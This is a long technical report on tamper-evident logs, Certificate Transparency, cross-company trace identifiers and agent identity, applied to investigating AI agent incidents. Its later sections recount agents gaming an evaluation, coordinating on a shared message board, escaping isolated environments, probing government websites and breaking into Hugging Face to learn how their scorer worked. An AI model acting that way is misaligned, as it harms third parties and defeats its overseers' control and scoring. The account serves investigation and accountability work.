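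| Failure | Cases | Cases that ended the log |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate never added despite a promise | 6 | 6 |
| Merge deadline missed | 5 | 0 |
| Outage lasting several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent tree heads | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Exposed signing key | 1 | 1 |

None of the known causes is operator fraud, though four failures remain unexplained. Ayer suspects that most failures came from logs that issue promises first and update the tree later, or that keep their data in ordinary databases. Investigators who find a broken log at Cedar should probably suspect bad engineering before deceit, although it would hide a deliberate omission just as well.

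### Monitors that missed certificates

Most domain owners depend on monitoring services to read the logs because the logs grow so fast. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, estimated that even the smallest adequate set grew by about 28 GB a day. They asked five of these services for all valid certificates of 1,000 popular websites and combined the answers into a reference list of 382,051 certificates. The most complete service, Censys, lacked 12.6% of the list, and the least complete, Google's, lacked 52.3%. The true gaps could be larger, because the list would omit any certificate that all five services missed.

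Ayer disputes these figures. When Kimura asked about the research on a mailing list (*Reliability of Monitors*, 2023), Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first page of his service's multi-page answers and had counted some certificates that browsers wouldn't accept. He also said they couldn't name any valid certificate that his service lacked. Ayer has a commercial interest, but his objections are specific and cast doubt on the 47.1% that Li and colleagues reported for SSLMate.

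*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence of gaps that doesn't depend on those percentages. It compared the answers of six monitors for 52 days and found 14 potential flaws. One monitor's search was case-sensitive. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers treat like the normal spelling, and a search for the normal spelling wouldn't have found it.

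Monitors may also be unable to keep up with a log. In April 2025 Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare wrote in the discussion *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* that his company was about 100 million entries behind on one log. The log's limits let Cloudflare download about 70 entries a second, but it needed about 120 to keep up, so the backlog grew by more than 4 million entries a day.

Certificate Transparency has nothing like Crosby and Wallach's labeled tree, so a monitor can't prove that a search returned every match. An investigator who asks Cedar for "all entries about Birch" has the same problem even if Cedar's log is perfect. The safest course is to get the whole log and search it independently.

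### Certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's domain name lookup service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were internal tests in which someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse.

All the certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first. Cloudflare operates its own logs and sells monitoring to customers. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. It also hadn't turned alerts on for all its domains, because its filters were too weak for the huge number of legitimate certificates it receives. Outsiders sent two warnings through its program for reporting security flaws, but staff misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list then reached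 the right team.

Even this late discovery depended on luck, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Browsers require logging, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 to look up names don't, so unlogged certificates would have worked just as well wherever users trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, though Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices didn't.

### Why browsers never gossiped

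The original plan for catching a log that shows different histories to different users was gossip, in which browsers would exchange tree heads. But browsers have no normal way to find or contact one another, and the 2013 specification left the method to a later document. *Gossiping in CT*, by Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, described three methods, including one in which websites would pass tree heads between their visitors. The draft expired, and according to Educated Guesswork, no browser is known to have adopted gossip.

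Privacy was another obstacle. To check whether a log has included a certificate as promised, a browser has to ask about that certificate, which tells the log's operator which site the user is visiting. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) points out that reporting a missing certificate to the browser's maker also reveals the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a late draft of the IETF standard, concedes that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, because a log could show different versions of its contents to different clients.

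Gossip would also have produced proof against logs but not against certificate authorities. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used a program that searches for attacks on security protocols to check who could be blamed for what. If browsers pass tree heads to an honest monitor, the monitor can prove that a log equivocated. It can't prove wrongdoing by the certificate authority, or even tell whether the hidden certificate was forged, because a tree head contains only a hash of that certificate. Comparing two of Cedar's tree heads has the same limit.

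### Several logs and sampled checks

Browser makers spread the trust over several logs instead. Chrome at first required a promise from at least one Google log, which in effect made Google the guarantor. According to Hardenize, Chrome dropped this requirement in April 2022. It now requires two promises for certificates valid for up to 180 days and three for longer ones, and in both cases the promises must come from at least two log operators.

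An authority would therefore need the help of at least two operators to hide a forged certificate from monitors, but it can choose which two. Treitz counts seven or eight trusted operators, depending on the browser, and concludes that all but one must be honest, or at least not cooperate with an attacker. Adding more operators makes outages less serious but gives an attacker more pairs to choose from.

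Chrome also checks a small random sample of promises, a method Stark and Thompson proposed in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* in 2020. By default, the browser looks up each sampled promise without revealing exactly which one it is checking. If Google has no record of the promise but should have, the browser uploads the certificate. For users who choose stronger protection, the browser uploads all sampled certificates.

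If Chrome checks each connection with probability p, and a forged certificate is used on n connections, the chance that Chrome checks it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an invented rate of 1 in 10,000, a certificate used 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being checked, but one used 100 times has only a 1% chance. Sampling would almost certainly have covered an attack on the scale of DigiNotar's, but it is weak against an attack on a few people, and a capable attacker could also block the upload. Treitz found that such auditing removes the need to trust the logs for the connections it checks, as long as the monitor behind it, which in Chrome's case belongs to Google, is honest.

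### Static logs and witnesses, up to 2026

A newer kind of log, the static log, stores its tree in fixed files that anyone can copy and cache, so it is cheaper to run and easier to download. Feisty Duck reports that the first one, Tuscolo, costs about $10,000 a year. According to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, these logs have to add entries within a minute instead of a day. Ayer recommends that a log not promise to include an entry until it has stored a tree head that covers it, which would remove most of the gap between promising to include the entry and being able to prove that it was included.

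Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certificate authority, planned to stop writing to its old-format logs on November 30, 2025, and to shut them down on February 28, 2026, according to Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. Chrome had still required one promise from an old-format log in case the new software proved unreliable, but in November 2025 DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that rule. In *Static Certificate Transparency*, the monitoring service Merklemap objects that the new format no longer lets users request an inclusion proof by giving a certificate's hash, and that Google's market power got it adopted without a standards body.

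Neither format stops a log from showing different trees to different users, so preventing this requires witnesses. A witness stores the latest tree head it has countersigned for each log. When the log's operator submits a new tree head, the witness requires a consistency proof and countersigns only if the new tree extends the old one. Users reject any tree head that lacks enough countersignatures.

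Suppose there are five witnesses and users require three countersignatures on each head. Two contradictory heads would need six signatures from five witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness wouldn't do. Users don't have to contact one another, and the witnesses don't have to see any entries.

Ewa Syta and colleagues proposed a large-scale version of this idea in 2016. Sigsum, a log for software signatures, relies on witnesses, and since 2025 a public witness network has helped new logs find them. None of the browser rules that Treitz describes requires witnesses for website certificates. That may change, because the IETF is drafting a format in which each authority logs everything it issues, and the certificate carries an inclusion proof and countersignatures in place of promises. The IETF is drafting it partly because quantum-resistant signatures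 are much larger than current ones.

Witnesses would suit Cedar's case better than gossip, because Birch and the regulator might never compare the tree heads they receive. Both could instead refuse any tree head without witness countersignatures, and Cedar would then have to show them the same log.

### What carries over to agents

*Right to History* (2026) is one of several proposals to record agents' actions in the same kind of log. The data structures are easy to reuse for agents, but Certificate Transparency works largely because of what certificates are and who checks them.

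Browsers reject a certificate unless it is logged, so a certificate authority that wants to deceive people has to log the deceptive certificate publicly or find dishonest logs to help it. Honest mistakes can also lead to rejection. Ayer's website, agwa.name, describes certificates that don't work on Apple devices because Apple hadn't yet approved the logs they used. An agent's action, by contrast, takes effect whether or not anyone logs it. For example, a payment sent by Cedar's agent arrives even if there is no record of it in a log.

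A bank could refuse any payment instruction that lacks a log's promise to include it, as browsers do with certificates. That would get the payment (c3) into a log. It wouldn't get the disputed entry, the arrival of the hold (c2), into one, because Cedar can receive a message and ignore it without anyone's approval. Fina's certificates show how much logging depends on enforcement, since outside browsers, logging them was close to voluntary.

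Certificates also contain little secret information, because websites show them to every visitor, but SSLMate describes organizations that objected to publishing the names of their internal servers. Agents' records contain prices, customers' details and private instructions. A company could publish only hashes of these records, but outsiders couldn't recognize a wrongful action from a hash, just as they can't use a tree head alone to prove that an authority wrongly issued a certificate.

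Finally, certificates are uniform, and a domain's owner can usually judge one by checking whether they requested it. By contrast, whether Cedar should have paid depends on Alder's instructions, the contracts and what its agent had read. The closest equivalent to a certificate is a message between companies. Birch knows which messages it sent and could search Cedar's log for the hash of its hold message. But no one in a browser maker's position can make Cedar log that message.

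## Trace identifiers and agent identity across company boundaries, 2010 to 2026

To find its hold message in Cedar's log, Birch needs something that both companies recorded about the message. A hash works only if both stored exactly the same bytes, but software often reformats messages on arrival. Engineers solved the same problem inside single companies with trace identifiers, labels that travel with a request so that anyone with the records can join them across systems.

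### Following one request through many services

In 2010 Google engineers described Dapper, a system they used to find out why some requests were slow. A single web search could involve hundreds of servers, each with its own records. Dapper gives each request a random trace identifier. Each piece of work on the request is called a span. A span has its own identifier and records the identifier of its parent, the span that requested the work. Engineers collect the spans that share a trace identifier and connect each one to its parent, which produces a tree showing which server called which.

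The clocks on Google's servers also differed, so Dapper used the caller's timestamps to set limits on the server's, much like the clock correction in the example.

Other companies built similar systems with incompatible labels. In 2020 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a standard, Trace Context, which puts the label in a header field called traceparent. Aion, which publishes extensions for agents, gives an example in its documentation. The field is a single line, with hyphens between its four parts:

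| Part | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | Version of the format |
| Trace identifier | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | The same on every message that belongs to the request |
| Parent identifier | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | The sender's current span, so it changes at each step |
| Flags | 01 | The sender may have recorded its own part |

Two optional fields can accompany it. The tracestate field holds data for particular tracing products, and the baggage field holds any values a company wants to pass along, such as a customer number.

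If Alder's order starts a trace and all three companies pass it on, all eleven events in the example share a trace identifier. Cedar's record of the hold's arrival (c2) lists the span in which Birch sent it (b3) as its parent, so an investigator can pair the two without comparing clocks or message contents. Once all the messages are paired, the investigator can work out the happened-before order. But the label contains only the immediate parent, so it carries much less history than a vector clock.

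A parent that appears in no company's records suggests that a record is missing. Like the test for consistent cuts, this check would not detect the omission if Cedar left out c2, because no other span has c2 as its parent.

Most software now produces these labels through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. In an example from the monitoring vendor OpenObserve, a request passes through six services, a queue and a database. Engineers see either one connected trace or six unrelated pieces, depending on whether the services pass the label on.

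OpenTelemetry also has conventions for AI agents, which give standard names to details like the model, the agent and the tool it called. *0033 Observability*, a proposal from the Kubernetes project, which makes software for running programs on many machines, adopts these conventions. It also notes that older rivals, such as OpenInference, are still in use, so someone has to translate their records before comparing them. Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions normally records prompts and outputs only if its operator turns this on. A trace of Cedar's agent might therefore show a model call between the hold and the payment, but not whether the hold was in the model's input.

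### Why traces break between companies

Inside one company, a single team can make every service pass on the label and send its spans to the same database, and nobody gains much by forging a label. No single team has that control across Alder, Birch and Cedar, and one of them could benefit from forging a label.

The labels are unsigned, so anyone can copy or invent one. Birch could put the purchase's trace identifier on an unrelated message to make it look like part of the purchase. Cedar could record the hold under a new identifier, so that a search for the original one would miss the hold.

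An honest company may also discard the trace identifier it receives. The W3C standard lets a service at the edge of a network ignore an incoming trace and start a new one. Otherwise, an outsider could run up the company's storage bill by marking millions of requests for recording, or make the traces useless by reusing one identifier. OpenTelemetry lets the service store a link from the new trace to the old one, which gives investigators a way to join the records without removing this protection.

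Companies keep only a sample of their traces and discard most of them before they could be useful. Dapper's first production version kept about one request in 1,024, which was enough to find slow servers but would probably miss any particular payment. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each keep 1% of traces and choose independently, the chance that all three keep a given trace is one in a million. If Birch and Cedar follow Alder's choice, which the flag in the header allows, the chance is 1%.

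Some systems decide which traces to keep after the requests have finished, and keep those of requests that failed or took unusually long. Cedar's payment went through quickly and without an error, so such a system might well discard its trace.

Sampling traces is harmless when an engineer can wait for the fault to happen again, but a company whose agents can spend money would be safer keeping every trace that involves an outside party, even if it samples the rest.

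### What MCP and A2A carry

Agents mostly reach outside systems through two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol.

Sardianos and colleagues write in the HANSARD paper that MCP has no audit primitive (a built-in way to produce a record that others can check) and that A2A has only a correlation identifier. The table compares these claims with the July 28, 2026 version of MCP and with A2A 1.0.

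| What an investigator needs | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| A label that joins both sides' records | W3C trace fields, if the software adds them | Message, task and conversation identifiers |
| The caller's identity | A name the client should give, unsigned | An Agent Card, which its publisher may sign |
| The other side's history | None | A list of tasks and their recent messages |
| A signed record of each action | None | None |

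The trace fields are new to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, though some software already used them. An accepted proposal from the MCP project fixed their names because logs would no longer match if each developer chose different ones. *Tracing MCP Agents Across the Client–Server Boundary*, an AI Engineer article based on a 2025 talk, describes the problem the fields address, which is that the work behind a tool call can become invisible when an agent makes the call through MCP.

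Software can support the fields without recording anything. Kludex (2026), in *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests*, added tracing to MCP's Python software, but the software discards the spans unless the user configures a way to record them.

Other changes in the July version make an investigator's work harder. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), MCP no longer has a session identifier, which had helped group an agent's calls to one server. A server that needs to connect several calls now issues its own handle, which the agent returns among the ordinary arguments of a tool call, so investigators will have to look for it in those arguments.

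The project is also phasing out the feature that lets a server send log messages to the client, and advises developers to use OpenTelemetry or the server's own error output instead. The messages include only what the server sends, but they give the company running the client its own copy, which it doesn't get if the logs stay on the server.

If a connection breaks, the client must resend the request with a new identifier. One intended payment could then appear in the logs as two separate requests, and an investigator would have to find out whether the server carried out both.

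A2A gives an investigator more information. Every message has an identifier, and related messages share a task and a conversation. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a function, new in version 1.0, that lists the tasks in a conversation. A client that has lost its own records can use this function to recover the tasks it has permission to see. If Birch had sent its hold through A2A, it could ask Cedar's server for the task and check whether the task included the hold.

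However, Cedar's server would answer from Cedar's own database, which Cedar could have edited before Birch asked. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also makes "opaque execution" a principle, so agents can work together without revealing their plans or tools. Birch could learn the status of its request but not what Cedar's agent did with it. Trace fields are available only through extensions such as the one from Aion, whose documentation marks it as not required.

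Sardianos and colleagues are therefore right that neither protocol has an audit record, but they understate what A2A offers. They attribute their claim to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). *AI Identity* makes the more specific criticism that MCP leaves records of tool calls scattered across the logs of individual tools, and that a call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy that authorized it.

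### Learning whose agent is visiting

A trace identifier joins records but doesn't show who made them. Websites have traditionally identified visiting software by a header in which it names itself, and anyone can falsify that header. The GDELT Project, which analyzes news coverage, described a visitor that it suspected was an agent. The visitor identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and technical details of its requests matched genuine versions of Chrome. GDELT was suspicious mainly because the visitor requested only dates for which items existed, as though it had read the pages, whereas a crawler would usually try every date.

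Account names can be just as misleading. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it.

Signed requests are a stronger form of evidence. A standard that the IETF published in 2024, RFC 9421, sets out how to sign chosen parts of a web request. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is adapting it for automated visitors:

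1. The operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent adds to each request the location of those keys, a signature, and the times when the signature begins and expires.
3. The site being visited fetches the keys and checks the signature.

Cloudflare publishes keys in this way for its own website scanner, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. In its public bot directory, Cloudflare separates bots that only their operator controls from bots that end users can direct. When a user directs an agent, the signature identifies the company that runs the agent but not the user.

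The signature is useful later only if the site has kept it together with the signed parts and the public key, since operators replace their keys. Under the drafts, a signature may cover little more than the site's name and the times, which would show that Alder's agent contacted Birch but not what it ordered. RFC 9421 also allows agents to sign the full address and a hash of the message body, which they should do for orders and payments. Even then, Birch's signature on the hold would not show that Cedar received it. That would require a signed receipt from Cedar.

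### Identifiers for agents, and their gaps

Naming an agent is more complicated than naming a company. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running copy, and the authority a person or organization has given it. Cedar's records could identify the exact model without showing which of fifty running copies made the payment.

Many companies can't tell their agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as separate identities. If all of Cedar's agents used one key, the bank's log would show the same key for every payment they made.

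SPIFFE, which is already used for ordinary software, issues a short-lived certificate to each running program after checking details such as which software image it came from. AIMS, a draft submitted to the IETF, adds a signature for each request and links the agent to its owner. The draft's security section still read "TODO Security" when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it. Other proposals let an agent carry credentials from one organization to another. One ties an agent's identifier to a hash of its model, so any change to the model makes the identifier invalid.

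A2A's Agent Cards, which list an agent's operator, skills and address, are self-declared. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, publishers may sign them, and clients should check the signatures. A valid signature shows who published the card, but the card's claims about the agent may still be wrong.

Otsuka and colleagues list five gaps that no current technology closes:

- **Intent.** Nobody can prove that an agent's reasoning matches what its owner wanted.
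- **Delegation.** After three or four handovers, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorized the action.
- **Integrity of identity.** Several copies can share a credential, and an attacker's text can take over an agent while its credential remains valid.
- **Governance.** Organizations set rules for agents they can't observe.
- **Cost.** Nobody has measured what it would take to verify every interaction among large numbers of agents.

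Delegation matters most in a dispute like Birch's. Cedar can check that the payment instruction came from Alder's agent, but not that anyone at Alder authorized it. Otsuka and colleagues add that no standard makes the logs of three organizations in such a chain consistent, or even compatible in format. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure for agents that work across companies.

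Even with these gaps, an identifier would narrow the search, because an investigator who knows the operator knows whom to ask for the remaining records.

### Finding the operator from public traces

Several investigations in 2026 began without knowing who owned the agents involved. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Reuters reported in early September that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own.

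Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI systems, searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that visits a web address for a user and reports what it finds. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced apparent agent activity back to March 6, with weaker signs from November 2025. On March 6, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally packed a small program into a web address.

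In May and June, agents also tried to break into the websites of the University of New Mexico's digital library, the data service Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They had apparently been looking up ordinary statistics and turned to hacking when normal requests failed. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that the attempts succeeded, but the scanning service also allows private scans, which they couldn't see.

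Transluce linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to OpenAI's agents by their targets, methods and timing. Thousands of requests through urlquery.net used the March technique, and they dropped sharply on the same day as the activity on the wiki. The timing is probably the strongest evidence, because two unrelated operators are unlikely to stop together. Shared targets are weaker evidence if the agents were working on a public test, since any company could run the same questions. On the day Transluce published its findings, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

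A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported on requests made through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. On June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude, unsuccessful attempt to bypass its filters. More than 10,000 requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of them fit one question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research.

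The tag is some evidence that OpenAI ran the agents, though anyone could have typed those letters. The match with the test question is better evidence of what the agents were doing than of who ran them. The purpose of some requests remained unclear because the archive did not include the agents' reasoning.

The evidence was weaker for Canada. The archive held 899 requests to the national library's search service, 13 of which contained attack code. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the requests to the company.

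By mid-October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed five cases, and for two of them it gave the model and operator as unknown. In one of those two, someone's agent had spread a program across 42 web addresses to analyze a jazz recording. For a third case, it named the models as versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok, but many people can use the same model, so its name alone doesn't identify the operator.

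Signed requests might not have helped the government sites, because the agents went through other services. The sites' logs would have shown requests from urlquery.net or Arquivo.pt, and any signature from the agent would have reached only those services. To trace the operator, investigators would have needed the services to verify the signature and keep it. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a separate inquiry based on public data, found that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so it couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. Only the operator's records could fill such gaps. The next section covers a case in which the operator and the victim both had records to compare.

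### The privacy objection

Giving every agent one permanent identifier would make these investigations much easier, but it would also let websites track people. An agent that books a medical appointment, looks for a lawyer and applies for a job would leave the same identifier at each place, and anyone who combined the records could learn a great deal about its user. Trace data can cause a similar problem. Trace identifiers are random, but the Kubernetes proposal would put the identity of the user who delegated authority in the baggage field, which can travel to other companies unless someone removes it.

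With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent can show a site that it holds a valid credential without revealing its identity or which credential it holds, and two sites can't tell from their proofs that the same agent visited both. Otsuka and colleagues point out that each check still leaves a record of when and where it happened, and that enough of these records would reveal a company's pattern of activity. They also see a deeper conflict between investigators' need to connect an agent's actions over time and privacy, which requires that nobody can. They know of no framework that meets both requirements.

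Sites could instead demand strong identification only for risky actions, which Otsuka and colleagues suggest as a direction for research. This would also spare small developers, who may be trustworthy but unable to afford the infrastructure. This approach seems sensible for payments. But the agents in Transluce's cases set out to look up public statistics, so such a rule would probably not have covered them until they started probing for weaknesses.

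Perhaps the most practical compromise is to give an agent a different identifier for each site and let its operator keep the list that connects them. Courts or regulators could request the list when they have reason to. The US stock-market audit trail already handles customers' names in much the same way. For agents, the operator would have to hand over an honest list, and an operator under suspicion is hard to trust with that unless it gave a hash of the list to someone else before the incident.

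## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: what the records could show

When agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies had detailed records of it. For four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, neither company knew that the other had records of the same event. Investigators have since reconstructed most of what happened, partly with rough versions of the methods described in earlier sections.

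### A test that reached another company

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it had trained for persistence and never meant to release, and a small part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

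Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed came from that group. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. From July 8 they left messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they all used, and some found a way onto the internet. They took over a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base. On July 11 they got into Hugging Face's production systems. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, they had taken credentials, source code and some private data.

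METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR counts about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

### One attack, seen from both ends

Hugging Face's best evidence came from outside its own systems. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the hijacked sandbox and matched them with logs from the company's own servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these actions occurred on July 11. The timeline includes only the actions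 that Hugging Face could recover, so the true total may be higher.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes what the attacker did, but the company could not identify the model behind the attack. Its staff first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, which refused to process the attack material. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would normally have taken.

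OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' runs, including their written reasoning. It also had the messages the agents exchanged and logs from its research network. These records gave a different picture of who had attacked and why.

Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". OpenAI's transcripts show about 700 agents. Many of them worked through the same sandbox, so they probably looked like one attacker from outside. An investigator who treated them as one participant would wrongly assume that each agent could have known everything the others had already done, as in the earlier example of Cedar's fifty agents.

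Hugging Face also inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR could read the agents' reasoning and found that, within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce correct answers. The agents wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' runs. METR did not check these labels closely. OpenAI had the same transcripts and still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

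The accounts also disagree about some times. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face dates the first recovered command with full control of the sandbox to 04:01 UTC on July 9, while OpenAI puts the first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. OpenAI may have listed only what it could confirm, while Hugging Face recovered an earlier command. A time-zone mistake is also possible, since California is seven hours behind UTC in July. The companies could probably resolve the discrepancy by comparing the times of a few commands that appear in both sets of logs.

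OpenAI and METR also differ by seven hours on when the first message appeared, probably because OpenAI counted a test entry. OpenAI dates the first message-board entry after July 6 to 16:01 on July 8, but METR dates the main board's first message to about 23:00. METR reports that the agent that started the board spent seven hours making test entries before it wrote to anyone.

### How two investigations became one

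OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, the connection emerged the next day. The agents had stored stolen data and tools in someone's account on an outside storage platform, which the report calls Organization 1. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account, so they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own intrusion. It also reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

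The matching credentials were fairly weak evidence of a single incident. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and two unrelated attackers could have found the same ones. OpenAI's report says only that the match made a single incident "possible". The storage account was weaker evidence than it looks because its credentials had also leaked. The hostname was much stronger evidence because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research. Together, the three matches made coincidence unlikely.

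None of them was an identifier meant for this purpose, such as a trace identifier or a signature on the agents' requests. The companies made the connection because OpenAI asked for help with credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

METR reports that on July 10, the day before the break-in, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as coming from bots because they arrived from an OpenAI server. Hugging Face's logs may therefore have already linked OpenAI to suspicious requests. But OpenAI was a customer, so traffic from its servers would not have looked strange.

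### What the outside investigators received

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. They interviewed researchers but could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to request each set of data.

The investigators' final analysis used two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The investigators identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files in it. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many of these were millions of words or word fragments long.

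The messages were hard to understand without the transcripts. Many contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators at first took for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, when they had many more transcripts, they learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had assigned work to others. Until then, they had also been unsure whether each name on the board always belonged to the same agent.

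### Times rebuilt from glimpses of a clock

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available.

METR estimated when each step happened from the moments when an agent happened to see a real clock, for example when it ran a command that prints the date or received a dated reply from a website. Between two such moments, METR spread the time evenly over the agent's steps. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:20 at step 240. Step 210 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:05. That estimate would be wrong if the agent had spent fifteen of those minutes waiting for a single command.

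METR estimated times before the first clock reading and after the last by extending the pattern of nearby readings if that pattern was regular enough. Otherwise, it used the transcript's approximate start or end time.

METR tested the method by removing one known reading at a time and estimating it from its neighbors, about 139,000 times in all. The median error was 12 seconds. 90% of the estimates were within about a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

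These results probably make the method look better than it is. Clock readings tend to cluster, so a removed reading usually had another close by, whereas many ordinary actions did not. METR avoided part of this problem in a smaller check by asking OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, half of them clock readings and half actions between readings. The clock readings were right to within a few seconds, and the estimated times of the other actions were right to within a few minutes.

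The reconstructed times also fit OpenAI's table of events, as these three examples from the attack show. The comparison is not fully independent, because METR took some technical details from the companies' timelines.

| Event | METR | OpenAI (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | July 10, about 09:40 | July 10, 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first returns confidential data | July 11, about 04:40 | July 11, 04:38 |
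| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | July 11, about 16:00 | July 11, 16:07 |

Errors of a few minutes hardly matter when reconstructing an attack that lasted days. They would make the times useless in the payment dispute, where Cedar received the hold one second before it paid. But a transcript, like Cedar's log, also lists its agent's actions in order, and that order does not depend on the rebuilt times.

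Timing errors matter more when an investigator compares two transcripts. METR found three agents that seemed to have developed a technique before the agent whose version spread on the board. The three may have been first and failed to publicize it, but METR thinks the rebuilt times could also be wrong.

### Messages traced to their writers and readers

METR could often establish the order of events across transcripts without using timestamps. It had AI models search the transcripts for the action that wrote a message and the agents that later read it. Because an agent cannot read a message before another agent writes it, each write and its matching read give one step of Lamport's happened-before relation. The order of actions within each transcript gives the other steps.

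On July 11, for example, an agent called 38148c found a way to make a Hugging Face server return confidential data. An agent called CURRENT did the same and posted instructions. MARB051 saw this, dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organize the attack. Hundreds of agents joined in over the next few hours. If the transcripts show that each agent read the previous one's message before acting, we can know the order of events even if every reconstructed time is off by several minutes.

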